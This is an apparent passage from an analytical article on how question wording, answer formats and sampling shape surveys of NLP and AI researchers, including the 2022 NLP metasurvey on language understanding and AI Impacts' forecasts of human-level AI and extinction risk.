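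Their more important disagreement was about reasoning. Bender listed building machines with human-like reasoning as a question for AI rather than NLP. Goldberg had at first also thought that research on reasoning was "not about language anymore", but he changed his mind. He argued that people reason in language, and that working out what a speaker intends takes a lot of reasoning. The second point is a strong reply to Bender in particular, because she and Koller had defined understanding as recovering a speaker's intent.

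Goldberg also defended comparisons with closed commercial models when they are relevant to a paper's argument, because ignoring the best systems can make a result unconvincing. He took this position even though, three years earlier, he had co-written the proof with Merrill that some languages are impossible to learn perfectly from form alone.

In ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*, computational linguist David Mortensen wrote that no conference could be about "AI", because it is a marketing term that people have applied to everything from hand-written grammars to the behaviour of video game characters. He wanted linguistics, NLP and machine learning all to have a place at the ACL. He had seen a reviewer score a linguistics paper very low because its machine-learning methods were already well known, though in many such cases a more senior reviewer had stepped in.

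The argument continued two years later, when Philip Resnik gave a keynote at the ACL's July 2026 meeting on how computational linguistics relates to AI. The abstract published by ACL 2026 starts with the "statistical revolution" that changed the field from the mid-1980s. According to Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he described a "success catastrophe", in which the commercial success of AI based on language models has unbalanced the research community. He also treated NLP as the engineering branch of computational linguistics, whereas Goldberg had insisted that they are separate fields.

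The 16.2% figure is consistent with Bender and Goldberg's shared view that AI doesn't define NLP. But it doesn't cover NLP researchers alone, and Højer and colleagues say it may be too high because a survey about intelligence attracts people interested in the topic. The figure could also understate how many people work on the relevant abilities, because the option referred to technology that "qualifies for my notion of 'intelligence'". A researcher who works every day on improving how models reason, and who considers reasoning part of intelligence, might still have ticked only "practically useful" technology if their notion of intelligence is demanding.

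## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

Wording can change the answer greatly. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines could do every *task* better than people, and asked others when machines could do every *occupation*. The occupations group's date was 56 years later. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on the 2022 statement that a text-only model could understand language, so the effect of its wording is unknown, though nearly every phrase in it made agreement easier.

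### The text-only statement, phrase by phrase

The table goes through the statement in order, with an alternative for each part that would have changed how easy it was to accept.

| Phrase | What a respondent had to accept | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "Some generative model" | One model is enough, and it doesn't have to exist yet | "Today's best models" |
| "trained only on text" | The model gets no pictures, sound or sensor data | "trained on any data" |
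| "given enough data and computational resources" | Some amount would do, however large | "given the text and computers that exist now" |
| "could understand natural language" | Understanding is possible | "understands natural language" |
| "in some non-trivial sense" | One sense of the word is enough, unless it is trivial | "in the sense in which adults understand it" |

The phrase "trained only on text" is the only part of the statement that makes it harder to accept. Read literally, the statement means that at least one possible model, with some amount of data, would understand language in at least one non-trivial sense. To disagree, a respondent has to deny this for every possible model, amount of data and non-trivial sense.

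Qualifiers can make a claim easier to accept. For example, a man whose dog sits when he holds up a card with the word SIT on it could agree that some dog, given enough training, could read in some non-trivial sense, but still reject the claim that dogs can read.

The word "enough" does the most to make the statement about understanding easy to agree with, because it sets no limit on data or computing power. If a model trained on every book ever written failed, a supporter could reply that it needed more data. No failure could therefore prove the statement false, although a successful model could persuade people that it was true. The 2022 statement about scaling, by contrast, covered only data and computing power that could exist this century.

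The phrase "in some non-trivial sense" also conflicts with the survey's instructions, which told respondents to use "understand" as they thought the community should use it. Suppose a researcher thinks real understanding means recovering what a speaker intended, but accepts that recognising paraphrases is a lesser, non-trivial kind. She should agree if she follows the statement's wording but disagree if she follows the instructions.

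Only 51% of respondents agreed with this statement, fewer than its cautious wording would lead one to expect. Perhaps almost half really believed that no amount of text could produce any meaningful understanding. It seems more likely that many of them overlooked the qualifications and answered a simpler question, whether language models really understand language.

Michael and colleagues intended another statement in the survey, that governments should regulate NLP systems, as a weak one that any regulation would satisfy. Only 41% agreed. In the comments, respondents asked which uses it covered, whether it applied to developing systems or only to deploying them, and whether general laws on energy or data privacy counted. Some of the other 59% may oppose all regulation, but others probably answered a stronger statement than the one intended.

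### From "could understand" to "do understand"

Respondents never saw the paper's short title for the text-only statement, "LMs understand language". In a later table of opinions that tend to go together, the title is "LMs do understand language". Both versions blur a distinction made in the paper's introduction, between whether language models understand language and whether they ever will. "LMs could understand language" would have kept that distinction and added only one word to the original title.

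A press report, The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree*, made the result sound even more like a claim about existing models. It reports that 51% think "models like GPT-3" could understand language with enough data and computing power, while 49% "see no signs of this". The description of the 51% keeps most of the original qualifications, but the survey didn't ask whether respondents saw signs of understanding. A researcher who saw none in GPT-3 could still have agreed with the statement because she expected a later model to do better.

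The same article changes other results too. It reports that 73% see automation as "potentially problematic for society", but the statement was only that automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone looking forward to such a change would have agreed. The survey also found that 57% saw recent work as a step toward AGI. The article describes this as a view about large language models alone, but the statement also included reinforcement learning.

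### Leaving "understand" and "AGI" undefined

Michael and colleagues left both terms undefined to avoid prejudging the issue and because some respondents would have objected to any definition. They also considered the choice of definition an important part of the debate. That view is reasonable, but they didn't ask which definition each respondent had chosen.

The overall percentage doesn't show whether respondents disagree about what models can do or about what "understand" means. Suppose half of the respondents had a lenient sense of the word in mind and 80% of them agreed with the text-only statement, while the other half had a strict sense in mind and 22% agreed. The overall figure would be 51%, though the two groups might not disagree about models at all. The figure could also be 51% if everyone had the same sense in mind and disagreed only about what models could do.

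Only 3–5% of respondents called the understanding statements ill-posed, but the share who found them ambiguous could be much larger. The instructions reserved "ill-posed" for people who rejected the distinction between agreeing and disagreeing, or who thought the statement had no coherent interpretation. That option didn't cover someone who saw several coherent interpretations and whose answer depended on which one was meant.

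Vague statements also give respondents more room to signal an allegiance. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the responses as something between sincere beliefs and signals. A researcher who is tired of hearing colleagues dismiss chatbots as glorified autocomplete might agree that models can understand language mainly to show which side she is on. A precise statement makes this harder, since she would have to consider whether she believed that particular claim.

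### "Decisions", "nuclear war" and the missing middle answer

The catastrophe statement, which 36% accepted, drew a lot of criticism. Some respondents found the comparison with "an all-out nuclear war" too strong. Others objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems". They argued that AI systems don't have the agency to decide anything, because people choose the training data, the architecture, the tests and where to deploy the result.

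A respondent who held this view but also feared a disaster involving AI had to either endorse a description she thought was false or appear unworried. So the 36% may leave out some worried people who objected to the word "decisions", as well as those put off by the comparison with nuclear war.

One ethics statement in the survey by Michael and colleagues said that it is inherently unethical to develop systems to predict people's internal psychological characteristics, such as emotions, gender identity and sexual orientation. Respondents were almost evenly divided, with 48% agreeing. But some didn't want to group passing states with lasting traits, and others said their answer depended on what data the system used. Michael and colleagues conceded that a single item may not have been enough and suggested that future surveys might split it into several questions. The same change would suit the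 statements about understanding.

The lack of a neutral answer can also make a field look more divided than it is. If 20 of 100 researchers agree with a statement, 31 weakly agree, 29 weakly disagree and 20 disagree, the published result would be 51% agreement. If the survey had offered a middle option and everyone with a weak preference had chosen it, the result would be 20% for, 20% against and 60% undecided. Readers would then see a mostly undecided field instead of an evenly split one, even though the researchers' opinions were the same.

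Michael and colleagues left out the midpoint to make people consider where they stood. This has some merit, since a midpoint can also attract people who don't want to think about the question. But it can change the published figure a lot. In the University College London survey, leaving out the neutral answers adds 17 points to the share who thought AGI was inevitable.

### Comparisons that can't isolate the wording

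Two survey statements can get different results because they make different claims, not just because they are worded differently. This may be why the results differed for the 2022 statements about AGI and scaling.

Comparisons between surveys are even harder to interpret. The London team asked researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. As Portfolio points out, these results don't contradict each other. Someone can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still name misinformation first when asked what worries them. The samples also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the questions.

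*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard whose organisers asked the audience an almost identical version of AI Impacts' question on extinction. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had added a bracketed remark about AI progress being "unimpeded" and offered ranges to tick instead of a blank space for a number. They also asked more than two years later, and their respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Any of these differences could have raised the figure.

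A framing experiment measures the effect of wording by randomly giving some respondents one version of a question and the rest another. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, expertise and temperament, so a gap between their answers too large for chance must come from the wording. The 2022 metasurvey gave everyone the same statements, so it can't show how much its wording mattered. The AI Impacts surveys are the best source of such experiments on AI researchers, although none of them sampled from the ACL's conferences.

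### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

Katja Grace has led four editions of a survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, in which 352 of 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences responded. In 2023, her team widened the survey to six leading publication venues and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied. For the 2024 edition, whose results came out in September 2026, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

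According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. The team paid respondents and sent many reminders. Software took each person along a random path through the questionnaire, so most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, although critics have sometimes mistaken the random assignment for people skipping questions.

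### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts describes human-level AI in two ways and randomly gives each respondent one of them:

- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labour** exists when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

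According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents answering the occupations version in the 2023 edition were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a law against robot surgeons shouldn't have affected their answers.

Each date below is the year when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. The 2016 date for occupations is the survey year plus the forecast of 122 years.

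| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Logically, the dates for occupations should be no later than the dates for tasks. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do everything a surgeon does. If anything, "every task" should take longer, because it could include things nobody does for a living.

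Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising, and Portfolio reports that the team still doesn't know why it occurs after the latest edition. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and self-contained, such as summarising a report, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon dealing with an unexpected bleed. Some respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions.

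Earlier questions may also have contributed to the difference. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just estimated 60 years for surgeons can hardly answer 30 for all occupations. The tasks version had no such list. So the experiment shows the combined effect of the definition and the earlier questions, not how much comes from the word "occupation" alone.

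Comparing the 50% dates also makes the disagreement look bigger than comparing the 10% dates does. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Those dates are 10 years apart, while the 50% dates are 69 years apart. If a forecast rises by only a fraction of a percentage point a year late in the century, a small difference in probability can move the 50% date by decades.

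### Wording compared with the passage of time

In 2024, the two wordings produced forecasts 56 years apart. That gap is almost three times as large as the change in the forecast date for every task between 2016 and 2024, which moved 19 years earlier over a period that included ChatGPT's release. Newspapers tend to report the change since the last edition, which was 5 years between 2023 and 2024, from 2047 to 2042.

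The wording can even change the apparent direction of the trend. From 2016 to 2022, the predicted date for every task moved 2 years earlier, while the predicted date for every occupation moved 26 years later. Someone who saw only the occupation result would have concluded that researchers had become much more cautious, even though their prediction for tasks had barely changed.

Both dates have moved earlier since 2022. The occupations date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues tested this change among respondents who received one of the two answer formats and found a p-value of 0.0052, so chance is an unlikely explanation. New wording can't explain the shifts either, because AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical between editions. The change in a forecast between editions is therefore better evidence than any single date, although the move from two venues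 to six in 2023 changed who answered.

Forecast dates from different surveys may not be comparable, even when the surveys use similar terms. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a separate survey from 2019 that also used the abbreviation HLMI, but for "human-level machine intelligence". It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Impacts definition requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that did every task better but cost more than human workers could therefore meet the 2019 definition but not the AI Impacts one.

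### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies how people give their forecasts. In the *fixed-years* format, respondents estimate the probability that something will exist within a given number of years, such as 10 or 40. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, they estimate how many years it will take for that probability to reach a given level, such as 10%.

A perfectly consistent person would give matching forecasts whether asked how likely something is within 20 years or how long it will take to become 50% likely. If she answers "50%" to the first question, she would answer "20 years" to the second. Real people may take hints from the wording. A question about the next 10 years can make that period seem relevant, and a question about when something will exist can make its arrival seem certain.

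AI Impacts found in earlier editions that answers varied with the question format, so it has kept all its formats and combines the results. It uses one format throughout for each respondent, to avoid confusion. Combining the results keeps them from depending on a single format, but it doesn't show which format comes closer to what people believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

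### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts asks each respondent one of three versions of its main question about catastrophe. All three are about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause and the deadline differ.

| Cause and deadline | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 10% |
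| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The 10% is illogical for the group as a whole, because losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could end humanity and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. People probably gave higher answers to the question about control because it described a scenario they could picture, while for "future AI advances" they had to think of one themselves. Psychologists have often found that people judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that contains it.

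Adding a 100-year deadline didn't change the median, although a risk within 100 years can't be larger than the same risk over all time. Respondents might think nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or they might have paid little attention to the deadline.

A small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, because people like round numbers and many answers pile up at those two. This seems to have happened between the 2023 and 2024 editions. For the version about AI advances with no deadline, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. For questions about dates, the wording mattered far more than the year of the survey. Here, the two had the same effect on the median, which was also 10% for the 2023 version about control.

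Every respondent also estimated the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" in a separate question, which had a median of 5% in 2023. AI Impacts argues that the results are robust because all four questions had a median of at least 5%. This is a fair argument that the typical respondent does not consider the danger negligible, but it is less helpful to anyone who needs a more exact figure. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% across the questions, so it could be reported as a minority or a slim majority depending on the question.

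### One in twenty or one in 15 million

Changing the form of the answer has the largest known effect. In 2023, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely human extinction was by 2100. When respondents answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. In a follow-up with the same group, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

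The second answer implies that human extinction this century is 50 times less likely than the lightning strike. Someone who wanted to dismiss surveys about AI risk could argue that people write "5%" simply to mean "very unlikely".

AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results. Someone who thinks the true chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1% and has no obvious reason to write 5%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, and it would be odd if those were sincere but the answers around 5% were all mistakes. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who hadn't, though one might expect more thought to correct the error.

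These are good arguments, but a more direct test would be to try the "1 in X" format on AI researchers, which nobody appears to have done. The follow-up also changed the format and added the lightning example at the same time, and the example might have pulled people's answers towards tiny numbers even if they had still been writing percentages. Nor is the lower answer obviously the better one. A person with no idea how likely extinction is will probably be guided by whatever numbers are on the page, so neither answer would be good evidence of what she believes.

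### A median without its question

People seldom repeat the survey question when they cite a figure in public debate. For example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, cited the AI Impacts survey on a programme by TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State. He said the median researcher saw roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep developing it.

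The 10% is correct for the 2024 edition, but the question covered both human extinction and permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people might survive without any control over their future. That is broader than whether AI "kills us all". A respondent could have reached 10% by giving 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how people divided their estimates, but that there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. The question also didn't include Scher's condition, "if we keep building it". Some respondents may have lowered their estimates because they expected governments to step in, and might have given a higher figure with that condition.

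VentureBeat's headline has a similar problem. It uses 2047, the 50% date for every task, while the article highlights 2037, the 10% date for occupations. A reader could not tell from those two dates that the 50% date for occupations was 2116. The latest edition can also be quoted accurately either to stress urgency, with 2042, or to calm people down, with 2098.

### A better set of questions about understanding

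A new survey could replace the word "understand" with descriptions of what people mean by it. This table lists one possible set of statements, all about models that learn only from text.

| Sense | Statement |
|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | The model can restate an unfamiliar sentence in other words as accurately as a fluent adult |
| Speaker's intent | From the transcript of a conversation, the model can tell what a speaker wanted as reliably as a fluent adult who reads the same transcript |
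| World model | As it processes a story, the model keeps an internal record of where people and things are, and uses it to choose its words |
| Grounding | With ten examples that link words to pictures, developers could connect the model to a camera so that it picks out objects it has only read about |
| The word itself | A system that did all of these things, but had never perceived anything, would understand language |

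Each of the four statements about abilities would have two versions, and the survey team would randomly assign respondents to one. Half would judge whether at least one model has the ability today, and the rest would judge whether at least one could have it within ten years, using text that people could realistically collect. Comparing the groups would show how far researchers distinguish between existing and possible models, which the 2022 statement can't show.

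Researchers who chose "disagree" in 2022 for different reasons would now give different answers. One who expected text-only models to fail would reject most of the four statements about abilities. One who expected them to succeed, but thought understanding required experience of the world, would accept all four and reject the statement about the word "understand". Someone who shares Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning lies mostly in the relations between concepts might accept all five.

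A small experiment could test the effect of the word "understands" directly. For sentence meaning, some respondents would read the claim that the model "understands" an unfamiliar sentence, with no mention of restating it. If far fewer of them agreed than respondents whose version mentioned restating, either the word itself puts people off or they take it to mean more than the ability to paraphrase.

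The form should also have a neutral answer and replace "ill-posed" with an option that is easier to choose, such as "my answer depends on a meaning that the statement leaves open". Respondents who chose that option could then say which meaning they had in mind.

The team should keep the original 2022 statement, word for word, so that readers can compare the results over time. It would have to come before the new ones. Otherwise people would answer it just after thinking about sentence meaning, intent and cameras, much as the AI Impacts respondents gave a date for all occupations just after thinking about surgeons and truck drivers.

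More precise statements have drawbacks. Six items take longer to answer than one, and busy researchers may give up. People could also argue about words in the new statements, such as "reliably" and "internal record". But disagreements about "reliably" are easier to resolve than those about "understand", because a survey team can replace "reliably" with a percentage.

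## Do the opinions form camps, and do researchers know what their colleagues believe?

In the 2022 metasurvey, people who thought a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to see recent work as a step toward AGI. But the association was weak, and roughly 40% or more of respondents belonged neither to the group that accepted both views nor to the group that rejected both. On average, respondents guessed the split on understanding almost exactly right, but they thought nearly half of their colleagues expected scaling to be enough, when only 17% did.

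### Which opinions go together

A rank correlation measures how consistently people who agree more strongly with one statement also agree more strongly with another, using only the order of their answers. It ranges from −1, when the two orders are exactly opposite, to +1, when they match, and 0 means they have no connection.

Michael and colleagues calculated it for every pair of statements. They ordered the answers from "disagree" to "agree" and put people who took no side in the middle. Leaving those people out gave nearly identical results. The table shows how the text-only statement relates to five statements on other subjects.

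| Statement (paraphrased) | Correlation with "a text-only model could understand language" |
|---|---|
| Recent large-scale machine learning is a significant step toward AGI | +0.42 |
| Scaled-up versions of established techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | +0.30 |
| NLP researchers should draw more on sciences such as linguistics and cognitive science | −0.30 |
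| The field focuses too much on scaling | −0.35 |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | −0.38 |

In a sample this size, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.11 or below −0.11, so these links are almost certainly real among the respondents.

To see what 0.42 means in practice, treat both answers as a simple yes or no. Of those who took a side, 51% accepted the text-only statement and 57% accepted the one about AGI. The share who accepted both would then be:

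0.51 × 0.57 + 0.42 × √(0.51 × 0.49 × 0.57 × 0.43) ≈ 39%

| | Recent work is a step toward AGI | It isn't |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only model could understand | 39% | 12% |
| It couldn't | 18% | 31% |

So about 30% of respondents would accept the text-only statement or see progress toward AGI, but not both. With no correlation, it would be 50%. Among researchers who accepted the text-only statement, almost one in four would not see progress toward AGI. These figures are approximate because the published correlation uses the full range of answers.

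### Optimists, pessimists and everyone else

Michael and colleagues suggest that the correlations point to two positions. An "LM optimist" (LM stands for language model) thinks scaling could solve most NLP problems and might lead to AGI. An "LM pessimist" thinks the field overrates scaling, considers AGI less likely and wants more insights from linguistics and cognitive science. But Michael and colleagues warn that the correlations are weak to moderate and that individuals don't divide cleanly between the two positions.

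The published percentages support the warning even without the correlations. Only 17% of respondents accepted the scaling statement, so at most about a third of the 51% who accepted text-only understanding also accepted it. The 72% who thought the field focused too much on scaling must include at least 45% of the people who accepted text-only understanding, even if everyone who rejected it is also in that group.

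If a full optimist has to accept the scaling statement and a full pessimist has to deny that recent work is a significant step toward AGI, then at most 17% of respondents were optimists and at most 43% were pessimists. That leaves about 40% or more who were neither. The scaling statement was extreme, though, and a milder one would probably have put more people in the optimist camp.

Michael and colleagues also looked for camps with **principal component analysis**, which summarises a long list of answers as a few scores. Shirt sizes work in a similar way. Chest, shoulder and arm measurements tend to increase together, so a single size captures most of the difference between two customers. If opinions in NLP went together like that, you could predict most of a researcher's opinions from a single score running from "for scaling" to "against scaling".

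They described each respondent with 101 numbers, covering the 32 agree-or-disagree statements and background facts such as gender and job sector. The best single score captured 11.7% of the variance, the total amount by which respondents differed. The next three captured 5.5%, 5.2% and 4.0%, and it took 34 scores to reach 80%.

The 11.7% is higher than the roughly 3% to 5% that the best score would have captured if the 32 opinions had been unrelated and equally varied. It slightly understates how much of the difference in opinion the score captures, because the total also includes background facts. But even if those facts made up a third of the total and were unrelated to the score, the score would capture only about 18% of the differences in opinion. Two camps are therefore a poor description of the field.

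Michael and colleagues informally call this first component "Scaling Maximalism", a slightly misleading name. "Optimism about language models" would be better. Researchers with high scores tend to think that text-only and multimodal models could understand language, that the carbon footprint of training isn't a major concern, that the field doesn't focus too much on scaling and that linguistic structure isn't necessary. The statement that scaling will be enough isn't among the five most closely tied to the score, possibly because 83% of respondents rejected it, so it did little to separate them.

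### A probable misprint

One entry in the list of strongest correlations looks wrong. It gives a correlation of +0.38 between the view that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value and the view that a multimodal model could understand language. Michael and colleagues kept this entry in the version published in the ACL's 2023 proceedings and don't discuss it.

The longer list in the 2022 version suggests what happened. There, Michael and colleagues give the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the survey, down to 0.28. Opinions about multimodal models closely follow opinions about text-only models:

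| | Text-only model could understand | Multimodal model could understand |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling will be enough | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Too much focus on scaling | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| Linguistic structure is necessary | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| Recent work is a step toward AGI | +0.42 | not on the list |
| Most NLP research is dubious | not on the list | +0.38 |

The text-only statement has a correlation of 0.42 with progress toward AGI, so the multimodal statement's correlation should be only a little lower. That correlation is not listed, but the strange line about "dubious science" has about the right value. Most likely someone entered "dubious science" where "progress toward AGI" belonged. The evidence is circumstantial, since the full set of correlations appears only as a coloured chart, but the line is too doubtful to cite as a finding without checking the data.

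### Guessing what colleagues believe

Respondents answered the meta-questions by picking a 20-point range, and Michael and colleagues averaged these guesses using the midpoint of each range. The table shows 16 of the 32 results, ordered from the most overestimated view to the most underestimated.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling will be enough for practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
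| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical challenges | 47% | 25% |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 47% | 36% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Recent work is a significant step toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| A text-only model could understand language | 49% | 51% |
| AGI should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% |
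| A multimodal model could understand language | 60% | 67% |
| Linguistic structure will be necessary | 38% | 50% |
| Strong built-in assumptions designed by experts will be necessary | 37% | 51% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | 58% | 72% |
| Automation could plausibly match the Industrial Revolution | 57% | 73% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will clearly inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | 42% | 61% |
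| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other relevant sciences | 53% | 82% |

Across all 32 statements, the average guess was off by about 12 points. The scaling statement had the largest gap. The gap in the last row is almost as large, since only 11% of respondents expected agreement above 80%.

Michael and colleagues take the accurate guess about text-only understanding as a sign that researchers know the issue is controversial. They may well be right, since people had argued about it so publicly, but respondents with no idea would also guess about 50% on average. Respondents' average guesses for five statements were 47–49%, while actual agreement was 17%, 25%, 36%, 51% and 67%, so only one of the five guesses was accurate. The guess about catastrophe is better evidence of knowledge because it was correct and well away from 50%.

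Respondents also misjudged where their colleagues expected progress to come from. They predicted that most would name hardware and data scaling as the source of the most influential advances, but the most popular answer was problem formulation and task design, which only 12% had ranked first in their predictions. These rankings are messier than the other predictions because a fifth of respondents put "other" first, apparently having numbered the list backwards. Michael and colleagues reversed those respondents' rankings.

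### The most confident guessed worst

The survey also asked people how confident they were in their guesses. Michael and colleagues report in the 2022 version that the "completely confident" had the largest average error, at 20.9 points, and the "slightly confident" had the smallest, at 18.5. The completely confident did worse even though they skipped more of the questions (11% against 5%).

Only 5% of respondents, about 15 people, were completely confident, and their error was significantly larger than that of just one other group. Comparing five groups involves ten pairs, so one significant difference could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that confidence did not predict accuracy.

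Every confidence group had a larger average error than someone would have had by ticking 40–60% for every statement without reading any of them. Counted as a guess of 50%, that answer would have been off by about 17 points on average over the 32 statements. The averages in the table are more accurate than the individual guesses because guesses that were too high partly cancelled out guesses that were too low.

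### Why were they so wrong about scaling?

One possible cause is that people with no strong impression guess near the middle. This clearly happened to some extent, since the average guesses ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. For 23 of the 32 statements, the average guess was closer to 50% than actual agreement was.

Caution probably doesn't explain the whole error on scaling. Respondents guessed that 73% would agree that NLP research has had a good effect on the world, and 89% did, so their guess was about three-fifths as far from 50% as the true figure. For the statement about benchmarks, it was about two-fifths as far. If they had been equally cautious about scaling, they would have guessed between 30% and 37%, but they guessed 47%.

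Caution also can't explain the guesses about linguistic structure and built-in assumptions. Actual agreement with both was already about half, but respondents guessed well below that. They must have had a definite but mistaken impression that their colleagues had moved on from such ideas.

Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion, particularly on social media, makes some views seem more common than they are. Enthusiasm for scaling was easy to find in 2022, and about three-quarters of respondents followed or discussed NLP on Twitter. This explanation fits the direction of the errors, but nobody appears to have tested it. A simple test would be to compare the Twitter users' guesses with those of the 69 respondents who rarely or never used it for NLP. If social media caused the errors, the second group's guesses should have been closer to the actual 17%.

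Researchers may also infer their colleagues' beliefs from what those colleagues work on. Someone who sees colleagues publish many papers on larger models could reasonably conclude that they believe in scaling, when many of them are only working on what reviewers and employers want. Perhaps most researchers thought there was too much work on scaling but took their colleagues' work as a sign of enthusiasm.

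Another possibility is that the guesses were accurate and the sample was unrepresentative. For scaling, though, the researchers who didn't answer would again need to have accepted the statement at almost three times the rate of those who did.

The survey probably overrepresented academics, which could matter for views about industry. Respondents guessed that 61% would say private companies have too much influence, and 77% did. But 82% of academics agreed, compared with 58% of people in industry, so the guess would be right for the whole field only if nearly nine in ten NLP researchers worked in industry. That is hard to believe, though the gap would be partly explained if industry's true share were somewhat larger than its share of the sample. The sample can't be the main reason respondents underestimated support for the statement about drawing on other sciences. Michael and colleagues point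 out that 68% of people in industry agreed with it, well above the guess of 53%.

Gender may also have affected the guesses. On linguistic structure, the guess of 38% was close to the 42% of men who agreed and far from the 65% of women. Respondents may have pictured a typical colleague, probably a man, since about two-thirds of the field are men.

### Does vague wording cancel out?

The argument by Michael and colleagues that vague wording affects guesses and answers alike holds only if people expect their colleagues to read a statement as they do. Suppose a respondent reads "practically any important problem" strictly and disagrees, but expects her colleagues to read the statement loosely, as saying that scaling will take the field a long way. She might guess that 47% will agree, and be right about how many would accept the loose version. If most of them also read it strictly, her guess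 will be 30 points too high because she misjudged how they read the statement, not what they think of scaling. Respondents therefore have to guess both how their colleagues read a vague statement and what they believe, and errors in the two guesses don't have to cancel.

Still, misreadings are unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Respondents overestimated how many people agreed that scaling will be enough and that text-only tests can measure understanding. They underestimated support for linguistic structure, built-in assumptions and ideas from other sciences, as well as how many people were tired of scaling and benchmarks. The statements were worded quite differently, so misreadings should have made the field look keener on scaling and benchmarks in some cases and less keen in others. Instead, the errors all made it look keener than its members said they were.

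Guesses were also among the most accurate for some of the vaguest statements. The words "plausible" and "understand" both drew complaints, but the average guesses about catastrophe and text-only understanding were within 2 points of the actual results. So the argument holds up reasonably well for the broad pattern, but less well for the exact size of any one gap.

Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 that such gaps can also help identify the right answer when only a well-informed minority knows it. The answer that is more popular than people predicted is often right, they argued, because those who know it also know that most others will miss it, and so predict low support for it. Michael and colleagues don't claim that this method identifies the truth about NLP. It wouldn't help on text-only understanding anyway, because agreement was only 2 points higher than predicted.

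### Do colleagues share a notion of intelligence?

In the Copenhagen survey, Højer and colleagues asked respondents how far other researchers in their field shared their own notion of intelligence. About 45% thought more of their peers would agree with them than disagree, about 20% thought they were in the minority, and about 35% were unsure.

More than 80% of respondents ticked each of generalization, adaptability and reasoning as relevant to intelligence, so for some who felt outnumbered, more colleagues may have agreed with them than they thought. But with 86%, 83% and 83% ticking the three criteria, the share who ticked all three could be as low as 52%. People who agree on those three could still disagree about whether intelligence requires consciousness, which 35% ticked. Respondents didn't predict a number, so their impressions of their colleagues' views can't be checked the way the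 2022 guesses can.

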